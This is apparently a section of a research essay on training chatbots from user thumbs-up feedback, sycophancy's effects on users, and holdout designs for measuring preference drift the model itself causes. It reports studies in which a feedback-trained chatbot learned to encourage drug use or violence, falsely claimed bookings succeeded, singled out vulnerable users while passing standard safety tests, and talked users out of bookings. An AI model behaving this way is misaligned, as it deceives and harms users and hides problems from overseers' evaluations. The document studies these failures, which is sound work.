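OpenAI's account of the update doesn't show that users' tastes had shifted. The update was in use for less than a week, and OpenAI reports no measurement of users' standards before and after it. A stable liking for agreeable answers would explain the favourable votes just as well. In its first statement, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, but the one trend it later described, the growth in requests for personal advice, is a change in what people ask rather than in which answers they like. The account also doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up signal, because the update included several other changes.

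### Training on simulated thumbs-ups

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when thumbs-up clicks are the main training target. The chatbot, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 with safety training, talked to users played by language models. The researchers trained it on the thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs these users gave, then repeated the cycle.

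Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-style conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user wanted to hear that. In a booking task where the tool always failed, it learned to claim success because users rated it badly when it admitted the error.

In the next experiment, only some of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these were just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from hints about their character and gave them that encouragement, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. A random sample of 500 conversations would include about ten with such users, so an average over all users could miss the problem. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

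Williams and colleagues tried two remedies:

- **Adding safety data.** This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it did improve the chatbot's scores on the standard tests.
- **Filtering out harmful conversations.** A second model removed them before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination.

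Most of these results concern weaknesses that the users had from the start. The closest case to changed preferences is a task where a user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Simulated users who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards, so the chatbot learned to play down the risks. The researchers call this setup unrealistic. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges and all the users were simulated, so the experiments show what this kind of training can produce, but not how often that happens in real products.

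### How people rate flattering answers

Real people tend to reward agreement at first. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,604 participants, comparing AI that endorsed the user's side of a personal conflict with AI that didn't. Participants rated the endorsing answers about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use that AI again. They also became more convinced they were in the right, and those who discussed a conflict from their own lives were 10% less willing to repair it.

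More flattery doesn't always earn more approval. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that answers seemed warmest when they were supportive but balanced, and in most conditions less warm once they became openly sycophantic. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people were less satisfied with a deliberately objective AI (average rating 3.76) than with the ordinary version (4.41), but the two versions with extra sycophancy didn't score higher than the ordinary one. Users may therefore rate a chatbot lower for becoming more objective without rating it higher for flattering them more than it already does.

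These studies measured first reactions. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether exposure changes people's verdicts. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one model that were more or less warm and personal, and the participants talked to their version every weekday for four weeks. At the first session, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions had fallen and ratings of the cold ones had risen. Ratings of helpfulness didn't differ.

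Votes from the first day would thus have overstated how much people liked warmth later on. But the warm versions also raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by about 6 points. Thumbs-up votes would show the decline in enjoyment but not this growing demand.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a similar trial for three weeks. People who discussed personal problems with a sycophantic AI felt increasingly understood by it, and more so than those with a neutral one. They also became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). In a separate experiment, 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were more likely than the others to say it understood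 them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

The effects are small, and the trials lasted only weeks. But random assignment shows that the AI caused them, which a log of ordinary votes can't show.

### Separating induced drift from outside drift

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) shows how hard it is to identify the cause of a change from logs. The study used a language model to search more than 500,000 conversations, which users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, for ones in which the AI might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Their share grew over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025, soon after new Claude models came out. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain this, because the share also rose within those topics. The study couldn't determine whether the new models caused the rise, more vulnerable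 people started rating conversations, or users became more open about their problems.

A company can do better by keeping a randomly chosen group of users, called a holdout, on an older model:

1. Before releasing the new model, assign a random group of accounts to stay on the old one for several months.
2. Save a fixed set of answers, including some in the style that the new model may spread, and have a random sample of users judge them.
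3. At the end, have both groups judge the same saved answers without knowing which model wrote them.

If A is the approval rate of the saved answers, the change splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{new group}}-A_{\text{start}}=\underbrace{A_{\text{holdout}}-A_{\text{start}}}_{\text{outside drift}}+\underbrace{A_{\text{new group}}-A_{\text{holdout}}}_{\text{induced drift}}$$

Suppose 60% of users approve of the saved answers at the start. Six months later, 54% of the holdout and 66% of the new model's users approve of them. Outside causes lowered approval by 6 points, and the new model raised it by 12. Votes on everyday answers can't replace votes on the saved set, because the two groups see different everyday answers.

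The old model influences its users too, so the "outside" part includes that influence. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with a system that does nothing, and Ibrahim and colleagues included a control group whose members didn't talk to the study's AI. A company can hardly stop its users from trying other chatbots, so a holdout can't detect an effect that all chatbots share. The rising standards on Chatbot Arena may be one such effect. The comparison also fails if dissatisfied users leave the holdout, unless the team surveys them too.

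The assignment has to be random. Kirk and colleagues also studied people who talked to the AI only once, but they didn't randomly divide participants between that study and the four-week one, so they don't treat differences between the two as proof of cause.

A holdout must be large to detect small effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about 9,400 people in each group, each giving one verdict. A 5-point difference takes about 1,500. If only 2% of people respond, detecting the 2-point difference means asking 470,000 people in each group, and those who respond may not be typical.

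Holdout users also miss out on improvements. If the new model raises approval by 10 percentage points and 1% of users stay on the old one, overall approval is 0.1 points lower than it could be. On a service with ten million answers a day, that is 10,000 fewer satisfying answers each day. The company also has to keep the old model running and apply urgent safety fixes to both models. If the update turns out to be harmful, though, holdout users avoid the harm.

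If members of the holdout judge some of the new model's answers, their votes can also be used to train a reward model that follows outside changes in taste with less influence from the new model. This is close to using the preferences people would have had without the AI, and it has the same drawback, because the reward model would also leave out anything worthwhile that users had learned from the new model.

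### Legitimate changes and two scores

A change that the model caused isn't necessarily bad. Tutors and therapists exist partly to change what people want. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone while an AI trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge when she is tired, but once she has energy she is glad of it and wants more nudges, even for times when she will be tired again. Her rewards are exactly the same as Bob's, but many people who would object to converting Bob would accept the nudge, so no rule based on the rewards alone can give the answer they want in both cases.

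A holdout can therefore show that a model changed its users, but people still have to judge whether the change was acceptable. Asking users afterwards is only a partial test. In *Who's in Charge?*, approval was below average where users had acted against their own values, often with signs of regret, but above average where they had adopted false beliefs. Other measures, such as people's willingness to repair a conflict or their satisfaction with their friends, are more informative here than approval.

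When a change in what users approve of may be legitimate, a team can report scores by both the old standard and the new one instead of silently choosing between them, as Chen and colleagues recommend for rising standards. Suppose 70% of today's users approve of the new model's answers, and approval of the saved answers has risen from 60% to 66%. Subtracting that rise from the new model's 70%, with both measured in log-odds, gives a score of about 64% by the original standard.

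The fixed score is based on what users approved of at the start and the current score on what they approve of now, so the objections in the table above still apply to both. A small gap between the scores is not proof that the model had little influence. In this example the gap is 6 points, but the holdout showed that the model raised approval by 12 points while outside causes lowered it by 6.
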